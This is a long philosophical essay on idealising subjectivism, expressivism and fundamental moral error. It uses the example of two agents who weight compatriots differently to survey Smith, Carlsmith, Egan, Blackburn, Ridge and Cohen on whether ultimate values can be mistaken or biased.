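These procedures are good at removing values that rest on a mistake. Ana's value doesn't rest on one, so it tends to survive unless the procedure includes impartiality from the start. If idealisation corrects only factual and logical errors, the agent keeps whatever ultimate values it happened to have. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose own best guess about ethics has been something like idealising subjectivism, points out that followers of David Hume should have expected this, since they think no amount of knowledge can settle what a person should want for its own sake.

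Suppose, then, that idealisation also removes every value that the agent could easily have lacked. Ana stops giving extra weight to compatriots and seems to turn into Ben. But Ben's values could have been different too, since he might have cared about animals as much as people, or about nobody. Once idealisation removes his concern for people and every other value of that kind, his utility function gives every outcome the same number c. The expected utility of any action A is then Σ c × P(O|A) = c, because the probabilities add up to 1. He therefore has no reason to choose one action over another, even though he knows everything and reasons perfectly.

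Most idealising theories aim for a moderate amount of change. *Towards Enhancing Moral Agency through Subjective Moral Debiasing*, a paper on how people fall short of their own moral standards, describes two constraints. The changes must be large enough that a thirsty man who mistakes a glass of petrol for water has no reason to drink it, but small enough that the result doesn't alienate the person whose values are in question. Many possible improvements fit within these limits, including calm, compassion, impartiality and reverence for authority. Calm might weaken the passions behind someone's moral preferences, though it sounds harmless. Even coherence leaves choices open, since someone who ranks avoiding harm above liberty, liberty above fairness, and fairness above avoiding harm could break the circle in several ways.

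The paper adapts a solution from the philosopher Connie Rosati, giving the idealised agent whatever improvements the actual agent would regard as morally authoritative under ordinary good conditions. This avoids alienation but makes the procedure conservative. Ana would presumably accept more information and reject compulsory impartiality, while Ben might accept both. Each would keep the weight they had before idealisation.

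### Can rationality supply values?

The dilemma rests on the assumption that reason supplies no values of its own, which Kantians deny. If they are right, an agent who lost every accidental value would still have values to act on.

R. M. Hare, though a utilitarian, also hoped to derive values from consistency. Michael Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, recounts that Hare came to rely on the principle that if someone knows how strongly she would want an outcome in another person's circumstances, she already wants it, just as strongly, for those circumstances. Hare took this to be a conceptual truth. On this principle, if Ana fully imagined being each of the 30 people, she would acquire 10 preferences for helping the compatriots and 20 equally strong ones for helping the foreigners, and would end up agreeing with Ben. Smith replies that the principle plainly isn't a conceptual truth.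 Ana can know exactly how much a stranger wants help without wanting it that much herself.

Smith has long argued that fully rational agents would share some desires. His current argument starts from the idea that an agent is something that can find out what the world is like and act to get what it wants. An ideal agent has both abilities to the greatest possible degree and has them robustly, so that slightly different circumstances wouldn't take them away. Suppose Ana can think clearly today only because she happened not to want to deceive herself last year. Her abilities are fragile, since a different whim would have ruined them. To be ideal, she must have a standing desire to possess these abilities and another not to interfere with her own later use of them. Smith therefore argues, against Humeans, that an ideal agent can't have just any ultimate desires.

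Smith then extends this to other people, who could also deceive Ana or get in her way, or might never have helped her develop her abilities. So an ideal agent must live among other ideal agents, all of whom want everyone to have these abilities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. He concludes that everyone has two moral reasons, to help and not to interfere, as well as a non-moral reason to do whatever else they want.

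The extension to other people looks like the weakest step. Ana's abilities are safer if others want to help her, but her own desire to help them protects their abilities, not hers. An egoist whose abilities are well protected might seem to have all she needs. Smith could reply that helpers are unreliable if Ana might harm them. But this seems to give her a reason to protect her helpers, who may not include everybody.

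Even if the argument succeeds, Ana may keep her partiality. The moral reason to help counts all 30 people equally, which gives 10 for her compatriots and 20 for the others. Her attachment to her compatriots counts among the other things she wants, and at full strength it adds 20 to their side. On this calculation, she should still help her compatriots if the attachment counts for more than half its full strength, since at half strength the two sides are equal (10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20). Smith doesn't give a formula for such weights and expects them to be vague.

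Humeans don't accept that rationality supplies even this much. Sharon Street defends the possibility of what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. One is a Caligula whose only ultimate aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. Another, borrowed from Derek Parfit, cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Both know all the facts and reason flawlessly. Street argues that they still seem mistaken to many philosophers because those philosophers picture ordinary people with one odd trait, who would probably be confused. A creature whose whole life fitted together around such aims would be more like an alien, and it is much less obvious that an alien is wrong about its own reasons. If Smith is right, however, Caligula isn't ideal, because torture interferes with its victims' agency. Neither is Parfit's man, at least when the Tuesday pain would be bad enough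 to stop him from acting.

### Can one mind hold all the information?

All these accounts need a fully informed agent, but it isn't obvious that there could be one. David Velleman, criticising Brandt, pointed out that the same facts can be vividly represented in different ways, and that people's reactions depend on which representation they get. Ana might respond differently to photographs of the 20 foreigners than to their letters, and nothing in the facts makes either the ideal way to present those facts.

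David Sobel objected that part of living in a closed religious community may be never having known anything else, so someone who tries this life after sampling a hundred others isn't having the same experience. One could wipe her memory before each life and restore all her memories at the end, but she would then judge each life through memories that no longer fit the person she has become. Rosati similarly objected that what people can appreciate depends on their characters. Neither a shy person nor a show-off can appreciate a party as the other does without becoming a different person. A being that could appreciate every kind of life would hardly be Ana, and it is unclear why its preferences should settle what is good for her.

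Carlsmith imagines a fully idealised version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, computing something that it can only compare to happiness and abstract jazz. The ordinary Carlsmith can create either that world or one full of happy puppies, and his idealised counterpart warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, he would agree if he went through the same idealisation. He still can't tell whether the process gave his counterpart insight or made it alien to him.

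One reply is to require less knowledge of the idealised agent. To choose between two groups of people, Ana needs to know what the aid would do for each of them, but not what it is like to live every possible life. This is reasonable practical advice, but if it is used to define value, someone has to decide which facts are relevant. Firth made his observer omniscient to avoid that difficulty.

### Why idealise?

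Even if one mind could hold all the information, a theorist who rejects realism must still explain why its reactions matter, as David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005). People trust a watch in good working order because it is more likely to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. Realists can trust idealised agents for the same reason, since they think value doesn't depend on anyone's reactions. But if idealised reactions make things valuable, they don't track any independent value, and preferring the reactions of a calm and informed Ana to those of an angry and ignorant one seems arbitrary.

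Sobel replied in 2009 that the obvious reason to idealise is to give the agent a more accurate idea of what her options would be like. This reason fits the example of the glass of petrol well. Carlsmith suspects that such examples make idealisation look easier to justify than it is. He lists eight cases in which people seem to be mistaken about what to value, and thinks only one is straightforwardly a mistake about what the valued thing is like. In that case, a man is devoted to a puppy that is really a robot without feelings. In another, a woman would drop the cause she is passionate about if she knew she had taken it up to impress a friend. She needn't be wrong about what the cause achieves. She would drop it because she dislikes having that motive, and this dislike is a further value.

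Enoch considers another reply, that idealisation only extends what people already do when they discount the moral views of the ignorant. He rejects it because he thinks ordinary moral talk also aims at objectivity, which realism explains better. Ben-Moshe defends a version of the reply. On his account, people start from each other's approval and disapproval, discover that ignorance and self-interest distort these reactions, and so imagine a spectator free of both. Since approval was the original standard, it makes sense to use the spectator's approval as the standard too. He adds that his theory allows whole societies to be wrong, which is much of what people want from objectivity, though he doesn't claim to have refuted realism. His reply justifies removing ignorance and self-interest, but Ana isn't ignorant and has nothing to gain from her choice.

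### Two experiences in a different order

The order in which an agent learns things may also affect the values it ends up with. Before her idealisation, Ana gives each compatriot twice the weight of a foreigner, so she has no preference between 10 compatriots and 20 foreigners. To become fully informed, she has to learn what it is like to spend a year rebuilding her home town after a flood, and what it is like to spend a year working in a clinic in the foreign country.

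If the flood comes first, strangers take Ana in because she is a fellow citizen, and she comes to feel that citizens owe each other something special. At the clinic the next year, she notices that the local nurses also put their own people first, which seems to her to fit this view. The weight she gives compatriots rises to 3, and she helps them. If the clinic comes first, she gets used to thinking of her patients as neighbours, and during the flood she is struck by how many volunteers have come from abroad. The weight falls to 1, and she helps the foreigners. Both versions of Ana know about the nurses and the volunteers, and neither has made an error of logic.

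If the two years were evidence about a correct weight, their order shouldn't matter, because an agent who updates her beliefs by the standard rules of probability ends up with the same credences whichever piece of evidence comes first. But those rules apply only when there is a hypothesis for the evidence to bear on, such as "the correct weight is 3". Idealising subjectivism can't supply one in advance, because on that view the correct weight for Ana is whatever weight she ends up with after idealisation.

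She could try to combine the two results. The average of 3 and 1 is 2, which leaves her exactly as torn as she was at the start. A vote between the two versions of Ana would also be a tie. Carlsmith suggests that an idealiser might simply tolerate some indeterminacy, and in this case it is limited. With 10 compatriots at stake, both versions would help them over 9 foreigners, and both would help 31 foreigners over them. They disagree only when the number of foreigners is between 10 and 30. So idealisation could still tell Ana that it would be a mistake to help 10 compatriots instead of 50 foreigners. (How far different agents would agree after idealisation is a larger question.)

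### Who chooses the procedure?

Within that range, someone has to decide which order counts. Carlsmith considers three ways to justify a choice of procedure and finds problems with each. The facts alone don't support one procedure over another, at least once the agent has all of them. Ana's actual opinions about procedures might, but she may be as torn about procedures as she is about foreign aid. Relying on those opinions would also make them infallible while leaving all her other opinions open to correction. Some people would also choose a procedure that permanently kept unwelcome facts from them.

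The third option is to ask which procedure an idealised Ana would choose, but this is circular until someone says how to idealise her. Requiring that the person a procedure produces approve of it doesn't help, because the Ana who did the flood first might well recommend doing the flood first, just as someone brainwashed by a cult would probably recommend the cult.

Some philosophers stop the regress by giving the decision to people who are only moderately ideal. In the doctoral dissertation *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001), psychologically healthy human beings choose semi-ideal observers, who then choose the traits of the ideal ones. Rosati's appeal to ordinary good conditions stops the regress in a similar way. Both are sensible places to stop, but "healthy" and "ordinary" bring in human values much as "normal" did in Firth's account.

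Carlsmith's last worry is that idealising subjectivism makes agents too passive. Suppose Ana should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has full information. She should then do whatever she would do in exactly this situation, which is what she is trying to decide. Predicting herself won't settle it, so she has to choose. Carlsmith thinks that choices like this help to create an agent's values, and that agents have to make such choices throughout idealisation as well as at the end. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow such a self.

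One objection is that a choice is arbitrary if there is no standard for it to meet. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out reply, but he notes that such choices differ from picking one of two identical tins in a shop, because the person isn't indifferent between the options. If he is right, Ana's idealised self is an adviser whom she may overrule. Learning that it wouldn't share the weight she gives to compatriots could give her a reason to think again, but it wouldn't by itself show that the weight was a bias.

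### An adviser that keeps the user's principles

Giubilini and Savulescu propose an "artificial moral advisor", software that would improve the user's information and reasoning but start from the user's own principles. It would gather facts, compare the options against these principles and recommend the one that fits best. A user who cares about the environment could find out which bin a cup should go in, and one who cares about animals could find a suitable restaurant. Like Firth's observer, the software would be consistent and free of emotion, and it would be disinterested unless the user told it to favour someone. Firth also requires the observer to be otherwise "normal", and here the user would fill that role by supplying the principles. All the software's advice about what the user ought to do would be conditional on those principles.

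The software would advise Ana to help the compatriots. It would advise Clara, whose pull towards what is near is a bias, to help the foreigners, if she had told it she values everyone equally. Users who can't state their principles could answer questions about particular cases, and the software would work out rules from their answers. This depends on the answers being stable, which is the problem Ana had with the pill.

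Giubilini and Savulescu expect some of the advice to be unwelcome and count this as an advantage. A user who wants to be altruistic in a strictly utilitarian way might learn that she should give away half her income. She could settle on a third, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian after all. If her ultimate values changed as a result, she would have changed them herself.

They would, however, build in "moral filters" that block any recommendation to kill or steal, so that the software doesn't help a psychopath do harm. They suggest consulting a panel of moral experts about which limits to include. They defend the filters on practical grounds, since liberal societies already enforce rules against violence even though philosophers disagree about the nature of morality. They also reject relativism themselves, and hope that later versions would nudge people towards more objective moral codes.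 A filter against murder wouldn't affect Ana. But if the panel decided that giving compatriots triple weight showed too little respect for foreigners, the software would no longer be working from her principles.

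## Can an agent coherently think that its own ultimate values are mistaken?

Suppose that, after idealisation, Ana still gives compatriots triple weight and Ben still weights everyone equally. Whether Ana can coherently think "I might be wrong about this" depends on what moral judgements are.

A moral realist can easily think that her own ultimate values are mistaken, since Ana's weight may differ from the true one even after idealisation. Error theorists hold that people who make moral claims intend to describe moral facts, but that there are no such facts. They can also think their own values are mistaken, but they think Ben is as wrong as Ana, so their view gives her no reason to move towards him. The thought is harder for other anti-realists. If "compatriots matter more" just means "I favour compatriots", Ana can be wrong only about her own psychology. Idealising subjectivism allows her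 to be mistaken before idealisation but not after it, because whatever she then values is valuable for her.

The thought is hardest to make sense of for expressivists, who hold that moral judgements express attitudes such as approval rather than describe moral facts. In *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, Bex-Priestley (2018) points out that someone who believes the cat is on the mat when it isn't has made a mistake, whereas someone who wants it to be there will be dissatisfied but needn't have made any mistake. If Ana's moral judgement is more like the want, it is unclear what she would be worrying about when she worries that her judgement is mistaken.

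Quasi-realists are expressivists who try to justify talking about moral truth and error as realists do. Many start from a thin view of truth, on which saying "it is true that stealing is wrong" is just another way of disapproving of stealing. This lets Ana call her own view true and Ben's false. But as Gamester points out in *Fallibility without Facts* (2021), it gives her no way to doubt herself, since calling her view true only restates it.

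### Blackburn's account of error

Simon Blackburn, who began the quasi-realist programme, argued in 1998 that to think one of his own opinions may be mistaken is to think that he might give it up if he had more of the qualities he admires in people who make judgements. These include information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He sees that others hold bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. He can examine these standards too, though not all at once. Blackburn compares this to inspecting a boat at sea, where one has to stand on one part to look at the others.

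The account works well for Ana before idealisation. She might suspect that she favours compatriots because she has never properly imagined a foreigner's life, and that she would give compatriots less weight if she did. This is a real doubt, and she can address it by trying to imagine such a life properly.

One improvement may also change her mind about what counts as the next one. Bex-Priestley imagines a hall of possible observers, arranged by how informed and sensitive they are. He most admires one called Irene, but Irene may admire Jon more than herself, and so on until the chain reaches Edna, who wouldn't change anything about her own position. When he fears that he is wrong to condemn the 2003 invasion of Iraq, he fears that Edna would disagree with him. (The chain might instead go on for ever or loop back. He would then look for a judgement that no further step overturns, or one that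 everyone in the loop shares.)

Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, distinguishes three sets of standards for judging such a series of changes: those the agent has now, those she will have at the end, and those she has at each step. He prefers to judge each change by the standards she has when she makes it. If a view would survive every series of changes that she endorsed by those standards, she has no rational way to give it up.

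### Egan's argument

The philosopher Andy Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argued in 2007 that Blackburn's account breaks down for errors that no improvement would remove. He calls a belief stable if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead her to abandon it. A fundamental error is a moral belief that is stable and mistaken. Applied to Ana, the argument runs as follows:

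1. Other people can be fundamentally mistaken. The coherent Caligula would go on approving of torture after every change that he counted as an improvement, and he would still be wrong.
2. On Blackburn's account, Ana's view is mistaken only if some improving change would lead her to abandon it.
3. If her view is stable, no improving change would lead her to abandon it.
4. So for Ana to be fundamentally mistaken, her view would have to be both stable and unstable, which is impossible. She can know this without examining any of her views.
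5. She can still say that Ben is fundamentally mistaken. To call his view mistaken she only has to reject it, and she can do that while believing that he would never give it up.
6. There is therefore a kind of error that others can make and Ana has a guarantee against. But nobody should claim such a guarantee, for the reason Blackburn himself gave about smugness.

Ben can use the same argument to give himself a guarantee and deny it to Ana. Ridge adds that the position looks barely coherent once an expressivist notices that every other expressivist is entitled to the same conclusion.

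Quasi-realists might answer that ordinary people never think about stable beliefs, so a programme for preserving ordinary moral talk can ignore such beliefs. But Ridge offers a sentence that comes close to expressing a thought about them. Someone might say that she believes something, has excellent evidence for it and doubts that further investigation will overturn it, but supposes that she might still be mistaken. That sounds normal, and Ana could well say it about her compatriots.

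### A stable view and a true one

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused two claims. The first is that a view is true if nothing the agent could recognise as an improvement would undermine it. The second is that a view is true if no real improvement would undermine it. Blackburn accepts only the second. Since people can fail to recognise an improvement, a view can be stable and still false. Ana could therefore think that her standards are defective, and that becoming more impartial, for example, would improve her even though she would never see it that way.

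Ridge and Bex-Priestley both accept that this exposes a slip in Egan's wording. But they agree with Sebastian Köhler, who objected in 2015 that Blackburn still hadn't described the state of mind Ana would be in. If calling a change an improvement expresses admiration for it, Ana has to admire greater impartiality to think it might improve her. By hypothesis she doesn't, and idealisation has left her with no doubts about what she admires.

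Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, finds a further problem. Blackburn says that one way to improve a false belief is to replace it with the truth, which guarantees that any belief that survives every improvement is true. But he also explains error as a failure to survive improvement, so his explanation of improvement partly depends on the idea of error. Because this is circular, Ana would learn nothing from it about what it means for her weight to be wrong.

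### Humility towards other people

In *Gibbardian Humility*, Lenman (2014) argues that Egan looks for smugness in the wrong place. Lenman thinks people are smug or humble mainly in conversations with others they disagree with and have to live with. He places the virtue between smugness and a craven lack of confidence in one's own convictions. He is himself "pretty smug" about the wrongness of torture and doesn't think this is a fault, though he remembers that history is full of people who were equally confident of views he rejects. He asks for reciprocity, meaning that Ana shouldn't expect Ben to be more open to changing his mind than she is to changing hers, and the same goes for Ben.

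An expressivist can accept this norm without supposing that she is immune to error. Lenman also conjectures that human disagreements are seldom fundamental, because people who argue with each other agree about so much else. He imagines "the Others", clever inhabitants of a distant galaxy whose morals are alien and perhaps horrible. He sees no point in calling them wrong, since nobody will ever have to share a community with them.

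This is good advice for people who can't tell how deep their disagreement goes. But Ana and Ben disagree fundamentally by stipulation, and they live in the same country and may have to run a joint aid fund. Lenman thinks such a case would be a political tragedy, but that neither of them would be cut off from the moral truth, because he thinks moral truth isn't objective enough for that to be intelligible. So he defends Ana's courtesy towards Ben, but agrees with Egan that she can't coherently think her own ultimate values are mistaken.

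### Would and could

Ridge tries to show that an agent can coherently doubt even her stable ultimate values. He is extremely confident that his pen would fall if he dropped it, but he hasn't completely ruled out that it might float. These thoughts are consistent because "would" concerns situations close to the actual one, whereas "might" covers every situation he hasn't ruled out. A value is stable if no improvement would change it. Ridge can therefore think that no improvement would change his view that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, while allowing that some very unlikely evidence could. He is confident that a moral saint whose word he trusted wouldn't deny this view if asked, but he doesn't give the possibility a credence of zero.

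Egan's defender can respond by strengthening the definition. Ridge calls a belief hyper-stable if no possible series of improvements could overturn it. He counts a series as possible unless the agent has ruled it out with certainty. He concedes that Ana couldn't judge her view hyper-stable and also think that it might be mistaken. But he argues that she shouldn't be so certain of any substantive moral view. Able philosophers have defended the error theory, for example, and it would be arrogant to give their arguments no credence. If Ana's mistake is to be so certain, then her inability to think that her view might be mistaken is no objection to expressivism.

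This is a strong reply for actual people, since nobody knows how they would react to every argument and experience. It helps less with the idealised Ana, who knows all the ordinary facts, including the psychological fact of whether any change she endorsed would alter the weight she assigns. If she knows that nothing could, her certainty isn't arrogant. Ridge could answer that no mind could have such knowledge, or that philosophical doubts about nihilism would survive it, but then Ana is less ideal than she was supposed to be.

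### Bex-Priestley's concession

Bex-Priestley thinks that Egan's conclusion holds even for people who aren't certain that any of their views is stable. It is enough that one of their views might be. An expressivist who considers that possibility has to accept this conditional:

*Necessarily, if my judgement is stable, then it is true.*

To deny the conditional, Ana would have to think that her judgement could be both stable and false. On Blackburn's account, she would have to approve of a process of changes that she thinks her judgement might not survive, while also thinking that her judgement must survive every change she considers an improvement. These thoughts are inconsistent, because the changes she approves of are the same as the changes she considers improvements. No realist would accept the conditional, and Bex-Priestley concludes that quasi-realism fails to let expressivists say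 everything that realists can.

Ridge had considered a similar objection and answered that people judge their hypothetical selves by their actual standards. If he imagines becoming far more dogmatic, he can call that version of himself mistaken. This reply works when he wouldn't now endorse the imagined change. It doesn't seem to answer Bex-Priestley's case, in which the agent keeps her current standards and applies them at every step.

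Expressivists who accept the conditional can treat Ben in three ways. They can hope that he would eventually agree with Ana, so that nobody has a stable false view. They can say that each view is true relative to the person who holds it. Or they can keep Ana's guarantee and deny it to others, as Bex-Priestley does. He doesn't think this makes him conceited, because he still believes that any of his moral views, even the most basic, may be wrong and that many people are better at ethics than he is. He rules out in advance only that he has a false view he could never correct. He can then look at the people around him and find that they could correct their false views too.

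Bex-Priestley even counts this as an advantage over realism. A realist has to explain why she should trust her own moral faculties over Caligula's, but an expressivist can't coherently regard herself as hopeless. According to him, the problem with Caligula is that Caligula lacks the features of a decent moral inquirer.

That answer is much less comfortable when the other person is Ben. He has the same information and powers of reasoning as Ana, and he may be just as kind. He seems to lack only her attachment to compatriots. If Ana says that he can't see the truth without it, she is assuming that the weight she gives compatriots is right. She has also finished improving, so she can no longer hope to correct her view if it is false, and she lacks Bex-Priestley's reason for modesty, which is that he expects his views to change.

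### Is survival the right test?

Egan's problem arises from explaining doubt about a view as doubt that it would survive changes the agent approves of. Beddor, following the philosopher Mark Schroeder, objects that this explanation gives ordinary sentences the wrong meaning. It implies that "it might not be wrong to eat meat" means the same as "I might not disapprove of eating meat if I were idealised". Expressivists insist that the two sentences differ in meaning when "might" is removed, since "it is not wrong to eat meat" expresses the speaker's attitude and does not report what she would feel after idealisation. It would be odd if adding "might" to both made them equivalent.

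The strategy is also uncomfortably close to Firth's ideal observer theory. Bex-Priestley denies that he is committed to that theory, since he claims only that the best hypothetical observers believe truths, not that their believing something makes it true. The distinction is real, but Ana must still accept that her stable view about aid is correct, which is a substantial conclusion to draw from a theory about the meaning of moral words.

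Gamester defends a version of Blackburn's idea in which people have norms for choosing between norms. Ana's inquiry succeeds when her outlook improves by her own standards, and these higher norms can themselves change as she inquires. Where two reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally, he appeals to indeterminacy. For Ana and Ben, this would presumably mean that neither weight is determinately correct. The asymmetry disappears because Ana no longer says that Ben is simply wrong. She must also stop saying that she is simply right, which seems a reasonable concession. But this solution depends on which outlooks count as reasonable, and if Ana judges that by norms that favour loyalty to compatriots, Ben's outlook might not qualify.

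### What is an anti-realist unsure about?

People who reject moral realism still worry about moral questions. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor, an anti-realist, suggests replacing the phrase "moral uncertainty" with three more precise ideas.

An agent who defers to moral reflection discounts her present intuitions in favour of the values she would reach if she were perfectly wise and informed. She can be wrong about what those values are, as she can about any other fact. If realism is true, her reflection may also lead her to the moral facts, so the strategy makes sense whether or not realism is true. Someone with a conservative strategy protects certain convictions from the start, while an open-minded person delays forming them until she has learned as much as she can. Gloor thinks both extremes are unwise for most people. Even an open-minded person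 has to make judgement calls about how to reflect. Years of reflection in comfortable isolation, for instance, might make her lonely or remove the sense of urgency that drew her to a cause. If she may trust herself with those judgement calls, it is hard to say why she may not trust an existing moral conviction.

An agent's values may instead be under-defined. Careful reflection may then leave her undecided, or small changes in how she reflects may lead her to confident but very different conclusions. Either way, she has no unique set of idealised values to discover. One example is the Ana whose weight depended on whether the flood or the clinic came first. Before she reflects, she may feel unsure which weight she "really" holds, but she couldn't find out by learning more about herself, because it isn't settled.

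The remaining idea is metaethical uncertainty, or uncertainty about whether moral realism is true. An anti-realist who gives realism a credence of 0.1 can think that there may be a correct weight and that she may have missed it. Some people act as if realism were true because they think their actions would matter less otherwise. Gloor distinguishes two versions of this wager. He finds the version about moral facts that can't be reduced to natural ones question-begging. He thinks the version about moral facts that are natural facts gives a reason to act as if realism were true only to people without existing moral convictions. Ana has convictions, so on his view she could reasonably decline this second wager.

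*Value uncertainty* sorts the possibilities more finely. In Ana's case, before idealisation, its four types look like this:

| Type of uncertainty | What the agent doesn't know | Ana's version |
|---|---|---|
| Present | What she values now | Is her weight a value, or a pull like Clara's? |
| Informational | What she would value with better knowledge or beliefs | Would working in the foreign clinic lower her weight? |
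| Predictive | What she will value later, for whatever reason | Will she care less about her country in old age? |
| Idealised | What an ideal version of her would value | Would that version keep the weight of 3? |

Predictive uncertainty does not involve error. Ana can expect misinformation or old age to change her values without thinking that the new ones will be better. The other three types of uncertainty allow her to be wrong about herself. Realists have reason to care about these types too, since moral philosophers use intuitions as evidence.

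The post also describes two conditions that resemble uncertainty. Dana wants to maximise welfare and also to respect people's rights absolutely. These values conflict, but she isn't unsure which is hers, because she has both. Eric is certain of his values but pretends to have doubts so that other people will listen to him and adopt his view. By Lenman's standard Eric is smug, since he wants others to be open to persuasion when he isn't.

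After idealisation, Ana knows what she values, what she would value with better information and how her values will develop. If her values are under-defined, she knows that too. None of the four types of uncertainty remains. Only the metaethical question could be left, and she can use it to doubt her weight only if she gives realism some credence. Neither list includes the doubt Egan described, which is about whether the weight is correct, not whose it is.

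### Degrees of moral confidence

Beddor offers expressivists a more direct account of that doubt. When a student called Ava says that she believes eating meat is wrong but might be mistaken, he takes her to be expressing some credence that it isn't wrong, rather than predicting what would happen to her belief under idealisation. Ana can likewise, before idealisation, coherently give a credence of 0.2 to her weight being mistaken even if her belief in it survives. If she then learns that the belief has survived, she can remain 80% confident. She couldn't say that she is rationally certain of her weight but might be mistaken, which would sound odd from anyone.

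This would answer Egan, because Ana could doubt her own idealised view in just the way she doubts Ben's. But Beddor and Ridge both need expressivists to make sense of credences in moral claims, and Michael Smith argued in 2002 that they can't. Smith pointed out that a moral judgement varies in three ways:

- **Certitude** is how confident the agent is that, say, passing over compatriots is wrong.
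- **Importance** is how wrong she thinks it is.
- **Robustness** is how well her confidence holds up as new information comes in.

A desire varies only in its strength and in how stable that strength is over time. Stability could represent robustness, but strength would then have to represent both certitude and importance. Suppose Ana is 90% confident that passing over compatriots is slightly wrong, to degree 2, while her sister is 30% confident that it is very wrong, to degree 6. If strength of disapproval is confidence multiplied by degree, it is 1.8 for both sisters (0.9 × 2 and 0.3 × 6). An expressivist with only that number couldn't distinguish the sisters' judgements.

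Ridge once tried to measure certitude by how strong a moral motive is relative to the agent's other motives. He reports an objection from Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson, who developed Smith's problem in 2008. Someone who falls in love acquires powerful new motives that have nothing to do with morality, so all her moral motives become relatively weaker. Ridge's account then absurdly implies that she becomes less certain of every basic moral view, including that cruelty is wrong. Measuring absolute strength would avoid this problem, but it is hard to see what strength of desire would count as 0.8, or as complete certainty. Credences in a claim and its denial also have to add up to 1, whereas someone can strongly want two incompatible things.

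The best reply comes from Andrew Sepielli, who built on Allan Gibbard's idea that judging an act wrong involves an attitude towards blaming people for it. The expressivist can then represent importance by the severity of the blame, certitude by how strongly the agent approves of that blame, and robustness by how stable this approval is over time. Ana strongly approves of mildly blaming people who pass over compatriots, while her sister weakly approves of blaming them severely. The extra structure isn't ad hoc, since Gibbard had introduced it for other reasons.

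Sepielli's account distinguishes between the sisters, but it doesn't explain why degrees of approval should behave like probabilities. Beddor proposes replacing approval with planning, so that Ana's credence is the degree to which she plans to blame. He claims only that this has a better chance of meeting the objections. Ridge thinks a scale from 0 to 1 could come from his later theory, on which moral judgements involve intentions to reject some standards and live by the rest, but he leaves out the details when he discusses Egan. He also mentions James Dreier's worry that, although credences usually show up in the bets people would accept, it is unclear what bet could reveal a credence in a basic moral claim. Realists have the same difficulty, since nobody could look up the correct weight to settle the bet for them either.

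Even if the numbers work, they may not measure uncertainty in the idealised Ana's case. For a realist, her 0.2 reflects ignorance of something that could in principle be found out. On an expressivist account, it is a partial commitment, and she has no further information to wait for. Dana's commitments are divided too, yet she isn't uncertain. An ordinary unsure person differs from Dana because she wants to keep looking before she makes up her mind, but Ana has finished looking, so she doesn't differ from Dana in this way.

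## Does the accidental origin of a value make it a bias?

Ana's parents taught her to look after her own country first, while Ben's taught him that a stranger abroad counts as much as a neighbour. Suppose Ana learns, before any idealisation, that she would weight everyone equally if she had grown up in Ben's town. She didn't choose her parents, and her birthplace has no bearing on how much compatriots matter. Many people would say she has found out that her value is a bias.

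If a bias is a systematic departure from a standard, an accidental origin does not by itself make a value a bias. The value may still meet the standard, just as a guess may be correct. At most, its origin is evidence that it doesn't. Philosophers have studied this kind of evidence mostly in connection with beliefs, so it makes sense to start there.

### Oxford and Harvard

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school because moving from Montreal to Europe sounded more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to separate analytic truths, which are true by the meanings of their words ("all bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic ones, which aren't. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. O. Quine, rejected the distinction. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were bad. But most philosophers of his generation who studied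 at Harvard reject the distinction, and in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Cohen (2000) admits that in some sense he accepts it because he went to Oxford, which is no reason to think it is sound.

Cohen doesn't mean that he has no reasons for his belief. He means that his education, and not the quality of his reasons, explains why he believes one thing and his Harvard counterpart another. He turns the worry into an argument:

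1. It isn't rational to believe p rather than a rival claim q when you know you lack good reason to.
2. You lack good reason if you can't justifiably believe that your grounds for p are better than other people's grounds for q.
3. Many people can see that they believe p because of their upbringing, which didn't give them better grounds than believers in q have.
4. So these people's beliefs are irrational.

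Cohen isn't sure that the argument is sound, but he finds it hard to fault. It doesn't apply to people raised to think the earth is round, because their grounds really are better. Cohen can't exempt his belief in the analytic/synthetic distinction by saying that Oxford gave him an especially deep case for it, since Harvard presumably gave its students an equally deep case against it. Giving up only religious and political beliefs as hopelessly emotional doesn't help either, because the analytic/synthetic distinction is about as unemotional as a topic can be.

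The rival believer can be imaginary. Cohen grew up in a communist home and remained a strict egalitarian. He imagines an identical twin, raised in a politically moderate home, who tolerates some inequality. He says that meeting this twin would disturb his confidence, even if the twin had no new argument.

Ana is in much the same position, since she has no reason to think that Ben's parents reasoned worse than hers. But Cohen's argument is about grounds for believing a claim. He remarks that it is fairly easy to accept that the past shapes people's feelings, but more unsettling that it shapes their beliefs, because that calls the beliefs' rationality into question. So Ana needs to know whether her value is more like a belief or a feeling.

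The political philosopher Brian Barry gave Cohen an example that falls between the two. Two people see the same play and agree about its good and bad features, but weigh them differently and so disagree about how good it is. Barry didn't think either of them had to be irrational. Cohen replied that each can reasonably persist in their view if they think their own judgement or sensibility is better, but he finds it peculiar for them to persist if they put the difference down to their backgrounds alone. This seems right if there is a fact about how good the play is, but otherwise it is hard to see what either of them is getting wrong.

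### When an irrelevant cause matters

Ronald Dworkin answers worries like Cohen's by saying that if Cohen has good reasons for his belief, he can count himself lucky to have gone where people taught him those reasons. Vavova (2016) objects in *Irrelevant Influences* that this answer would let people ignore any evidence of their own unreliability. For example, someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine shouldn't count herself lucky.

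Another answer is that the same evidence can make more than one belief rational, so Cohen and his Harvard counterpart may both be rational. Vavova points out that a rational belief can still be false, and that people can violate their own standards of reasoning without noticing. Miriam Schoenfield thinks such cases are generally safe from worries about origins, but she makes an exception of Cohen because he may have violated his own standards in this way.

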